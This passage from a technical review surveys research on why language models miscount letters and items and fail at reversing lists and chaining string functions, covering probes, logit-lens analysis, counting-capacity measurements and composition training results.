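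The networks learned the word tasks easily. On the character tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. The next table shows how many training steps the networks needed to reach a set accuracy on the character tasks with four-letter words. The last column is for networks with an added module that gave them each token's characters.

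| Words in vocabulary | Parameters | Steps, ordinary network | Steps, with character module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | more than 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | more than 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Cosma and colleagues attribute the delay to what people leave out when they write. People rarely mention that "strawberry" contains a w, because any reader can see it. The letters of a word are like common-sense facts, which also rarely appear in text because everyone takes them for granted.

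For the abruptness, they borrow a theory from Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. Percolation theory describes how scattered links join up into a network. Here each link is a fact such as "this token contains an r". While the model has learned only a few links, they form small separate clusters. Past a critical number, most of the clusters connect, and the model can suddenly apply what it has learned to tokens in general. The theory predicts that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to

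√(V × K)

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and K the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should then multiply the steps by √2, or about 1.41. In the table, the ratio is 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter networks and 1.36 for the largest ones. If the networks simply needed to see each word a certain number of times, the ratio would be 2.

The scoring may make the improvement look more abrupt than it was, because an answer counted only if the whole sentence was right. A sentence of 16 four-letter words has 64 letters. A network with a 90% chance of getting each letter right will get about 0.1% of such sentences right, and one with a 99% chance will get 53%. Steady progress on letters would look like a sudden jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but cite Lubana and colleagues' finding that less strict measures turn upwards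 at the same point.

When Cosma and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, their ordinary network did not learn the character tasks at all. Real text should make learning easier, because random words lack the clues that Sato and Sasano found in real vocabulary. But the network had only 10 million parameters, and the table suggests that larger networks learn much sooner. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, which fits with Xu and Ma's finding that GPT-4o could count letters almost perfectly when it wrote out its steps.

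### Inside a letter-counting error

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), examines whether models that count letters badly still encode those letters internally. The researchers tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, along with the instruction-tuned version of each. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the next token had to be the answer. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often across the 10,000 prompts, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

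The six models scored close to that, and Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "one". Most of the instruction-following versions alternated between "one" and "two" and scored around 40%.

Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the count from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible count and predicts the count with the highest sum. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and layer, and tested it on words it had not been trained on. In most layers of every model, the probes were right more than 80% of the time at the last token of the word. They did equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

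In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers compared probe accuracy at three places in the prompt. Probes for the letters within a single token were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where the probe had to predict the count for the whole word, accuracy remained above 80%. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy was always below 80%. Some of the information was evidently lost between the word and the answer.

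Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the model the wrong answer became more likely than the correct one. A model normally converts activations into token probabilities only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there. Across about 100 wrong answers per model, the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one widened in the last layers. The final layer alone raised the probability of the usual wrong answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen and 7 in Llama. Datta and colleagues conclude that late components suppress a correct count that the model has already encoded.

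This measurement is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. The gap widens whenever the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct answer loses none. The researchers also used only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that in smaller Llama and Qwen models, the logit lens first gave a number as the likeliest token between 75% and 88% of the way through the network. Part of the late change may therefore be the model settling on an answer.

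Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, which tests whether a component affects the output by copying its activations from one run into another. Suppose the model favours the right answer, one, when counting the a's in "apple". The researchers then run it with "ada" in place of "apple", replace one component's activations with those saved from the first run, and measure how far the output moves back towards "one". If a single component carried the count, copying its activations should restore most of the original preference. No attention head did this, and most of those that helped restored less than 5%, so the information seems to be spread in small parts across many heads. One head in Qwen's last layer moved the output 10% to 15% in the wrong direction, which gives some independent support to the idea of suppression.

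### What the probes leave uncertain

Datta and colleagues take their results to mean that the models encode the answer but fail to use it. The models may instead encode only the information needed for the answer, and the probe computes the answer from it.

A linear probe can add, so it may produce a letter count that the model never computed. Suppose the activations at the end of "strawberry" record separately that "str" contains one r and "berry" contains two. A probe can learn to add these numbers and correctly predict three, even if the model never adds them. The model's wrong answer would then be a reasoning failure, because it had both numbers but didn't add them.

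The probe's task is also easier than the model's. The researchers built a separate probe for each letter, so the letter to count is fixed in advance, whereas the model has to identify it from the prompt. An accurate probe for r might only be detecting general knowledge of the word's spelling, which would be present whatever the question was. Researchers could check this by asking the model about the b's in "strawberry" and probing for the r's. If the probe were just as accurate, it would be detecting the spelling rather than an answer to the question.

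Word length is another possible cue. Words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe that detected only length would beat chance. Datta and colleagues used no further control tasks because testing on new words rules out memorisation, but such testing doesn't rule out the length cue. The probes' 80% also isn't directly comparable with the models' 33%, because the probes had to recognise words without the letter as well, which may be easier than telling two from three. For a rare letter such as q, zero and one were probably the only options, so guessing would give 50%.

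Despite these objections, information about letters clearly reaches the middle of these networks, so the errors can't all come from a complete lack of spelling information. But the experiments don't establish that the middle layers contain the finished count. They also used fairly small models that had to answer in a single forward pass, so they don't show how often a larger model or a reasoning mode would fail in the same way.

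### Is a readable count one that the model uses?

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with lists of whole words, which a model can count without knowing any spelling. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, they asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still recover the true number 85% to 96% of the time. A probe trained on randomly shuffled answers was right only about 7% of the time, so the probing method alone doesn't explain the high scores.

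They also trained probes to predict the answer the model was about to give. When the model answered wrongly, these probes were right only 40% to 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to read from the activations than the model's own reply was. But a longer list also takes up more tokens. If a model tracks its position in the text, its activations will change steadily with the length of the list, and a probe can convert them into a count whether or not the model uses those activations as a count.

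Venkatesh's probes have the same problem. Venkatesh asked five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters how often "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Three answered wrongly, including the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which answered 8, and the 3-billion-parameter version, which answered 14. The probes predicted the count almost perfectly in Llama, but there were only 13 prompts, each one word longer than the last, so the count and prompt length rose together.

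In the smaller Llama model, the logit lens showed the most likely number changing to 8 in the feed-forward part of one late layer. Before that point, the most likely number was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so this component replaced one usually wrong number with another, although Venkatesh describes it as overwriting the correct count. Venkatesh also switched the component off, which changed some of the answers but never produced the right one.

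The larger Llama model gives better evidence of a readout failure. It normally answered 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words. Venkatesh replaced the output of one late feed-forward component with its average output for lists of different words, and the answers became 11, 11 and 13. The model must have had at least an approximate count available, since its answers came much closer to the truth without retraining. Putting commas between the words also helped the model, which then correctly counted ten apples, and nine when a banana replaced one.

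Dai and Fan tested whether models use a count that a probe can read. In six open models, probes could read the number of items in a sequence at every depth. Dai and Fan shifted the activations that encoded this number, as though the model had counted more or fewer items, and checked whether the answer shifted too. In three models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. The other three models' answers did not respond to the shifts. An accurate probe can therefore find a count in a model whose answers don't depend on it, at least not in the form the probe detects.

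Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes a geometric explanation for readout failures. A model's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a quantity such as a count corresponds to a direction. The output stage also has a direction for each token, and it raises a token's probability when the activations point that way. Garcia found that the direction for the count was almost perpendicular to the directions for the digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032, where 1 would mean the same direction. On this account, the count has almost no effect on which digit the model outputs.

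Garcia's prompts varied the length of the text separately from the number of items, so the probes could not rely on length alone. To test the explanation, Garcia retrained only the parts of Qwen3-8B's output stage that correspond to the digits 1 to 9. When the model had to choose one of these digits, its accuracy at counting things mentioned in a passage rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. Accuracy was about the same (60.3%) when the model could choose any next token in its vocabulary, but 0% when it wrote a reply freely. When Garcia instead trained a small add-on to the attention layers, accuracy in free writing rose from 7.2% to 83.1% on a mixture of tasks that included letter counting.

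The geometry explains less than Garcia claims. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so near-right angles are normal for any two unrelated quantities. The model also answered correctly after the attention training, even though that training left the early direction for the count almost unchanged. Retraining the digits' part of the output stage amounts to fitting another linear probe at the last layer, so its success is open to the same doubts. The attention training may have improved the model's counting as well as its ability to express a count it already had.

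The model may also fail to finish counting. Venkatesh cites a 2026 study of attention by Hasani and colleagues, which found that the number of layers in a transformer limits how far it can count. If a model runs out of layers before it finishes, later components have no correct total to suppress.

### Counting characters to place line breaks

One of the clearest cases of a model using an internal count comes from predicting line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this. Emails, computer code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks too.

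The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The text didn't state the width, but by the third line Claude predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability. Suppose the limit is 40 characters and the line so far is "Four score and seven years ago our". That is 34 characters, and adding a space and "fathers" would make it 42, so the line has to end. Claude receives only tokens, so it has to add up their lengths, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit.

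After Claude's first layer, a linear probe could predict the number of characters on the line with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues found that the activations for successive counts form a twisting curve, most of which fits into six dimensions. They warn that the probe's accuracy doesn't mean the model represents the count as a single quantity along a straight line.

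They then changed the count at a point where the line was 42 characters long, by replacing the activations in those six dimensions with the averages for other lengths. This changed whether Claude predicted a line break. Removing the activations that encode the count had a large effect on Claude's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Claude therefore uses this count specifically to predict line breaks.

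Breaking lines is easier than counting letters in some ways, because it requires knowing the length of each token but not its spelling, and a rough total is often enough. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to identify the exact number of characters, the typical error was about five, which is too large for almost any question about a single word.

The two tasks also differ in how often they come up in training. Gurnee and colleagues call line breaking extremely natural for a model trained on text, and suggest that the internal mechanism was so clear because Claude does the task so well. Even tiny models can do it given enough context. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) compared open models on line breaking and found that size alone does not determine how well they do it.

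An ability that serves one purpose may not be available for another. Someone who types a password every day can still hesitate when asked to spell it aloud, because they remember it as finger movements. A model could track the length of a line well enough to break it in the right place and still give the wrong number when a user asks how many characters it contains. Learning to predict line breaks trains the network to compare a count with a width, but gives it no practice in stating that count.

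## Do models still fail when every symbol is visible to them?

Many of the errors described so far involve letters hidden inside longer tokens, so it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the spelling or applies a faulty procedure. Researchers can avoid this problem by using whole words as the symbols, or single letters that each have their own token. If a model still makes mistakes, they must have another cause.

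### Reversing a list of words

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to reverse the order of the words in a list. The model had to move whole words, so it didn't need to know their spelling. It got 97% of the lists right when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 53% when the answer was an unlikely one.

Two of the examples contain the same nine words. GPT-4 correctly turned "paintings. the with pleased totally not was he True," back into an ordinary sentence. But when the right answer was "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings", it wrote "he totally" instead of "totally he".

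The rule for reversal depends only on positions, so a system that followed it would do equally well on both lists. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference, because the same words give much the same tokens.

McCoy and colleagues trace the gap to the way language models learn, which is by predicting text. Training makes some sentences more probable than others before the model has read the question, and these probabilities act like the prior in Bayes' rule:

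P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If a system had fully mastered reversal, P(input | answer) would be zero for every wrong answer, so the prior would make no difference. If the model has learned the task imperfectly, several answers fit the input to some degree, and the model tends to give the one that looks most like normal English.

A further test compares reversing a sentence with restoring a reversed one. The operation is the same, but only restoring produces normal English. With likely sentences, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when restoring and 86% when reversing. The older GPT-3.5 was right 74% of the time when restoring and 46% when reversing.

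Even on the unlikely sentences, GPT-4's score of 53% can't be luck, because nine different words can be arranged in 362,880 ways. The results suggest that GPT-4 follows a procedure that often works, but that it sometimes produces a more familiar word order instead.

The same bias affected counting. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of 1 to 100 different words and asked how many there were. Its accuracy correlated at 0.84 with how often the correct number appears in web text, and at 0.70 with the number's size. Once they accounted for frequency, size had no statistically significant effect. GPT-4 was therefore more likely to be right when the answer was a common number such as 100 than when it was a rarer one such as 83.

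### Does a reasoning mode remove the bias?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested a preview version of o1. It did better than earlier models on many of the tasks. But in all four tasks where the team varied the likelihood of the answer, including reversing lists of words, it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

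A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Accuracy in decoding it was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. Ciphers involve letters, so tokens may have caused some of the errors. But the coded texts in the original study were about equally improbable in each group, so the gap probably comes from how likely the answers were.

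o1 had mostly overcome another weakness of earlier models, which did much worse on rare versions of a task. GPT-4, for example, had sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. With o1, such differences nearly disappeared. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, although the second-letter version took far more reasoning tokens. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order.

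Written reasoning could preserve the bias in two ways. The model generates its working by predicting text, so a likely word can replace the right one at any step. It may also favour reasoning that leads to a plausible-looking answer.

### Finding an item from the end of a list

Reversing a list requires finding items by their distance from the end. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on newer models, using letters that were each a single token. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 27% of the time to identify the second-to-last letter in four-letter lists such as X, V, Z, Y.

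The researchers also tested longer lists, with three worked examples in each prompt. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 letters almost perfectly. When asked for the letter at a given position in a 20-letter list, it was right 83.9% of the time if the position was counted from the start, but only 16.1% of the time if it was counted from the end. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

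Counting from the end differs from counting from the start only by a subtraction. In a list of 20, the third letter from the end is the eighteenth from the start, because 20 − 3 + 1 = 18. The model could usually find the length and usually find the eighteenth letter, but it failed to combine these abilities in a single answer. Zhang and colleagues speculate that models label each item with its position from the start as they read, whereas its distance from the end is unknown until the list is over.

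Reversing a whole list may be easier than these questions imply. After writing the last letter, a model can find the letter before it in the list and doesn't have to count from the end each time.

Written reasoning helped the larger models. On 20-letter lists, it raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average accuracy from 63% to 94% across four tasks, two that required counting positions from the start and two that required counting from the end. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained little or nothing, though the 256-token limit on reasoning may have cut some of their attempts short.

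Extra training on questions about positions also helped. It raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's score on a different task, working out the value of short Python expressions about lists, from 32.2% to 70.8%. Part of the original weakness therefore came from a lack of suitable training.

### How far can models count identical items?

Dai and Fan used an even simpler task. They gave models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many a's there were. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single number. Dai and Fan started with one item and added one at a time, asking one question at each length.

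From the results, Dai and Fan calculated each model's counting capacity, the length up to which it usually gives the exact answer. Their method divides the record at some length k and assumes one accuracy up to that point, p₁, and another beyond it, p₂, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. Suppose the model got c₁ of the k shorter sequences right and c₂ of the m longer ones. The likelihood of this record is

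p₁^c₁ × (1 − p₁)^(k − c₁) × p₂^c₂ × (1 − p₂)^(m − c₂)

The capacity is the value of k that maximizes this likelihood. Dai and Fan reported a limit only if two accuracies fitted the record clearly better than a single accuracy did.

This method prevents an isolated slip from determining the result. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model counted correctly at some length longer than the one where it made its first mistake.

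The measurements cover 205 models available up to August 2026, many of them tested with reasoning both on and off. In 256 measurements, the model reached a length beyond which most of its answers were wrong. Nearly all the others ended because the model hit its limit of 8,192 output tokens. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
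|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Counting has improved far more slowly than other abilities. The median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023, of which there were only four, to 56 for models released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. In Anthropic's Claude Opus series, capacity fell from about 620 to between 109 and 179 in later releases, while scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles.

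A limit of this size doesn't explain the strawberry error, since GPT-4o had a capacity of 50. But counting an item scattered among others, which is closer to letter counting, was harder than counting a uniform sequence. When six open models had to answer such questions immediately, they were right between 10% and 48% of the time, at counts they handled reliably in uniform sequences.

### Why the collapse is so sudden

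Counting fails too abruptly for occasional slips to explain it. If a model had the same small chance of error at every item, its accuracy would fall gradually, as (1 − ε)ⁿ. The sequence would have to become about seven times as long for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%, since ln 0.2 / ln 0.8 ≈ 7.2. In the ten models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, the drop typically spanned about one tenth of the model's capacity, so a model with a capacity of 300 would go from mostly right to mostly wrong within about 30 items.

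The wrong answers also follow patterns. Many are round numbers, which fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that wrong answers tend to be common numbers. Others are off by a round amount. Beyond its limit, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors, 32 of which were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when asked to write the number in words, so the fault wasn't in writing out the digits. When asked for only the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, on sequences of up to 479 items. The model had evidently kept part of the count and lost a hundred, possibly in its written reasoning.

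### Does the choice of symbol matter?

Counting a's and counting x's are the same task, so a system that followed the rule should be able to count equally many of each. Dai and Fan tested this by varying the symbol and the delimiter. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Claude Sonnet 4.6 could count 370 a's but only 53 copies of a Chinese character. These differences are too large to be noise, since repeated measurements of one model usually differed by no more than 20% to 30%.

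The number of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation within each model, so longer token sequences were not the main cause. Venkatesh found a similar dependence in small Llama models, which were biased towards particular wrong answers with repeated words but not with repeated digits.

Even so, the models mostly kept their ranking when the symbols changed. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and delimiter, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between combinations accounted for 6%. The rest came from noise and from symbols affecting some models differently than others. A model's capacity is therefore fairly stable, but its sensitivity to symbols is evidence against the idea that models apply one abstract counting rule to any input.

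### Why reasoning seldom raises the limit

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. But capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

In 16 of the 77 pairs, the reasoning version ran out of tokens before its wrong answers could show its counting limit. Dai and Fan tested these again with four times as many tokens. The median change across all 77 pairs rose only from zero to one item, though ten of the 16 still had no definite counting limit. Most of the clear gains were in DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning.

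They attribute the lack of improvement to the difficulty of keeping one's place among identical items. To test this, they gave three models other long tasks in which every step had its own wording. The tasks were to follow a chain of links such as "this word points to that word", to apply a list of additions and subtractions to a starting number, and to follow the rules of a machine with four states. The table gives the length up to which each model was usually right, and "320+" means that the model had not reached its limit by the end of the test. The table also includes a test of copying the sequence of identical items, which only two of the models took.

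| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Copy identical items | 448 | – | 420 |
| Follow a chain of links | 299 | 320+ | 320+ |
| Keep a running total | 320+ | 320+ | 276 |
| Follow a four-state machine | 320+ | 320+ | 320+ |

Claude Sonnet 5 could apply 320 additions and subtractions in order but could count only 89 a's, so its difficulty with counting wasn't due to repeated addition. Summing a number's digits requires the same kind of running total as those additions and subtractions, unless the digits repeat.

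Claude Sonnet 5 could copy a sequence five times as long as the longest it could count, which complicates the explanation. If it had numbered the items while copying them, it might have counted much further. Adding numbers could disrupt the copying, but the model seems to have had a workable method for counting longer sequences.

The written reasoning shows that models often fail to carry out any method. Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 pieces of reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 434 of them, the answer didn't follow from the visible working. In 247, the model counted a list it was generating itself instead of the one in the question. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote that this had been a simulation. In 151, the model did count but made a slip, such as getting the size of the final group wrong. In 140, the model kept checking until it ran out of tokens.

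Correct answers didn't always come from the displayed working either. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and then gave the correct answer, 198. The displayed working may also be a summary of longer hidden reasoning, so it is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer.

### What happens inside a model beyond its limit

Dai and Fan's probes could read the count in all six open models they examined, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters, but this information deteriorated beyond a model's capacity. In the earliest layers they examined, the number the probe extracted still rose as the sequence grew, but in five models it rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 for each added item. In the last layer, it fell as the true count rose. No probe gave the exact count reliably at these lengths, so the early layers retained only a rough estimate of the count. The evidence therefore doesn't support a pure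 readout failure, which would require the correct number to be present.

Dai and Fan found stronger evidence about how models count within their limits by running a model on two sequences of different lengths. They replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items of one with those from the other, then added more items. If the model kept a running count in those activations, it should continue from the other sequence's count. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the answer matched this prediction exactly in 10 of 13 trials. The prediction held in 9 of 20 trials for Google's Gemma 4 and in 7 of 18 for the larger gpt-oss-120b.

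They repeated the procedure on a different task in Gemma 4. The model read where several objects were, then read two instructions to swap objects between locations, and had to say where an object ended up. Transplanting activations from a version with a different first swap moved the answer towards that version's result in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% when the researchers put the model's own activations back. The model could still correctly report the original first swap.

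With reasoning on, Gemma 4 reread the instructions and gave the right location in 38 of 39 cases despite the transplant. The swaps gave it distinct steps to work through, unlike a row of identical a's.

### Does counting capacity predict anything else?

Dai and Fan propose that counting tests a broader ability to keep track of a task in which every step matters and no single place in the text records the current state. They looked for evidence of this in scores on other tests.

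Counting capacity was most strongly related to time horizon, a measure of AI progress used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Across 24 models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.83. More capable models tend to do better at everything, so Dai and Fan controlled for a general index of capability. The partial correlation was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.87.

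They found this relationship by screening 66 benchmarks, and the best result of such a large search is partly luck. It remained significant after they corrected for the number of benchmarks (p < 0.004). But it is unclear whether knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions of its time horizon, because the estimated improvement in R² was 0.06, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.30.

The Claude Opus series also gives little support to the idea that better counting drives longer time horizons. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes, while capacity stayed near 600. The later Opus models would test this better because their capacity fell sharply, but METR's leaderboard did not include them when Dai and Fan made the comparison.

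Counting capacity correlated more weakly with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (0.24), and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (0.31). Its correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.60, but general capability explained this correlation.

Dai and Fan also tested how well 22 models could track swapped objects with reasoning off. Performance on this task had a correlation of 0.66 with counting capacity, which fell to 0.31 when the five Anthropic models were excluded. In the 13 models tested both with and without reasoning, turning it on typically let them track 4.6 times as many swaps but raised their counting capacity by only 7%.

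Dai and Fan acknowledge that they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also note that counting identical items is an artificial test of one kind of memory, and that the companies serving the models may add hidden instructions.

### Is a limit on memory a limit on reasoning?

Someone who loses track while counting 200 identical dots still knows how to count. Cognitive scientists would call this a limit on performance rather than competence, and could check by seeing whether the errors stop when the person crosses off each dot. Similarly, a wrong count of 200 a's is weak evidence that a model can't apply a rule, especially if it can carry out hundreds of additions in order.

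The comparison works best for models that have to answer at once. A reasoning mode gives a model something like pencil and paper, yet it usually didn't raise the limit. A model can't cross off items in its input, but it can try to copy them in numbered groups. Choosing and carrying out a method that fits the available memory is part of reasoning. A model that counts a list it invented may have done so because it ran short of memory, but it has also stopped following the procedure.

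Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the items landmarks, for example by putting each group of ten on its own numbered line. If reasoning models then counted much further, the main obstacle would be keeping track of their position. One of Dai and Fan's tests comes close to this. When Gemini 3.7 Flash counted a digit scattered among other digits, its capacity was 326, slightly below its 352 for identical items. The variety of digits gave no sign of helping, though a row of repeated digits may still contain few distinctive places.

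A one-line program can count any number of a's, so software would remove the limit, but the model would still have to copy the sequence into the program. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both made copying errors in sequences of more than about 450 items, so a program could count the copy correctly and still return the wrong number for the original. Dai and Fan recommend letting the software read the original text directly.

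## What happens when the functions are chained together?

Composition means feeding the output of one function into another, as in f(g(x)). It is a stronger test than the single functions because a system that has the rules for f and g should manage f(g(x)) without further training, while one that relies on memorised examples needs new examples for each combination. With 25 functions there are 625 ordered pairs and almost 9.8 million chains of five. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity rests on the same idea of reusing known parts.

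### A chain worked by hand

Take the word "mirror" and three instructions: reverse it, drop the first letter, and count the r's.

1. reverse("mirror") = "rorrim"
2. drop("rorrim") = "orrim"
3. count(r, "orrim") = 2

As a single expression, this is count(r, drop(reverse("mirror"))), which a computer works out from the inside.

The choice of word determines whether the test can catch skipped steps. "Mirror" has three r's, so a model that skips either of the first two steps will wrongly answer 3. With "strawberry", the dropped letter is the y, so a model that only counted the r's would still be right.

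A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model computed every intermediate value, because the model can take a legitimate shortcut. Counting ignores order, so reversing a word and dropping the first letter gives the same count as dropping the last letter of the original. For "mirror", it is enough to count the r's in "mirro" without ever writing "rorrim".

### Teaching a model to chain unfamiliar functions

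In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 25 string functions, such as removing vowels, doubling every letter and reversing. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from the name what the function did.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers showed the model the definition of one function at a time and collected its correct written solutions. They then trained it on these solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what func_16 does. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at problems more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. In this stage, one version of the model practised single functions and another practised chains of two. The test chains used functions that were absent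 from the second stage, so the model had been trained on them only one at a time.

A third version was trained on the same two-function chains, but with supervised training to imitate its own correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test problems.

| Second-stage training | One function | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | about 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
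| Reinforcement learning, chains of two | – | 64 | 27 | about 15 |
| Supervised training, chains of two | – | 15 | at most 2.6 | – |

The model in the first row could apply the functions individually but usually failed when two were chained. A model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time should get about 81% of chains of two right, but this one got less than 25%.

Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify what went wrong in responses to chains of three functions. Without reinforcement learning on chains, more than half the responses ignored the chain, for instance by applying one function and stopping, and more than a third misread its structure. After that training, no responses ignored the chain, and the main error was misapplying a single function.

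In one example, the model had to remove the vowels from "htoek", double each remaining letter, and then alternate lower and upper case. The correct sequence is "htk", "hhttkk", "hHtTkK". After only the first stage of training, the model alternated the case of the original string and answered "hToEk". After training on single functions, it left out the doubling and answered "hTk". The version trained on chained functions got the right answer, although it first doubled the letters of the original string and then corrected the mistake.

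Part of the early failure may come from the first stage of training, which used only single-function prompts and could have taught the model to stop after one function. The label "chain of two" is slightly imprecise. Yuan and colleagues count joining two strings as a function, and in one of their examples two functions act on separate strings before the results are joined, so neither receives the other's output.

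The supervised version did badly even on chains as short as those it was trained on. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model needed both reinforcement learning and training on chains. Reinforcement learning makes unsuccessful attempts less likely, whereas the supervised method discards them.

For chains of five functions, the model trained with reinforcement learning led the one trained without it by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. For chains of two, its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only helps a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, a model without it should catch up when allowed many attempts, which fits the result for chains of two but not for chains of five.

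Practice on chained string functions also helped with Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both string functions and Countdown, then gave it reinforcement learning on strings only. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% when the reinforcement learning included chains, but only to about 20% when it used single functions. A model that had practised string chains without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely. Countdown requires a search for the right combination, while a string chain specifies every step, so the model may have carried over a general habit of working through several steps before answering.

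### Do small errors add up to the failures?

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) uses the same string functions to test CWM, a model from Meta that simulates program execution. Meta's announcement, *CWM* (2025), describes an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained partly on records of Python programs being executed. CWM outputs the variables after each step of a program, including the intermediate strings.

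Rahmani tested each of the 25 functions ten times and kept the 15 that CWM got right at least 90% of the time. Its average accuracy on those 15 was 95.3%. Rahmani then built 100 random chains at each depth, where depth is the number of functions in a chain.

If each step is correct with probability 0.953 and errors are independent, five steps should succeed with probability 0.953⁵, or about 79%. Under the same assumption of independence, the dth root of the observed accuracy at depth d is the accuracy per step that would produce it.

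| Depth | Predicted from single functions | Observed | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 87% | 58% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 82% | 39% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 79% | 25% | 0.76 |

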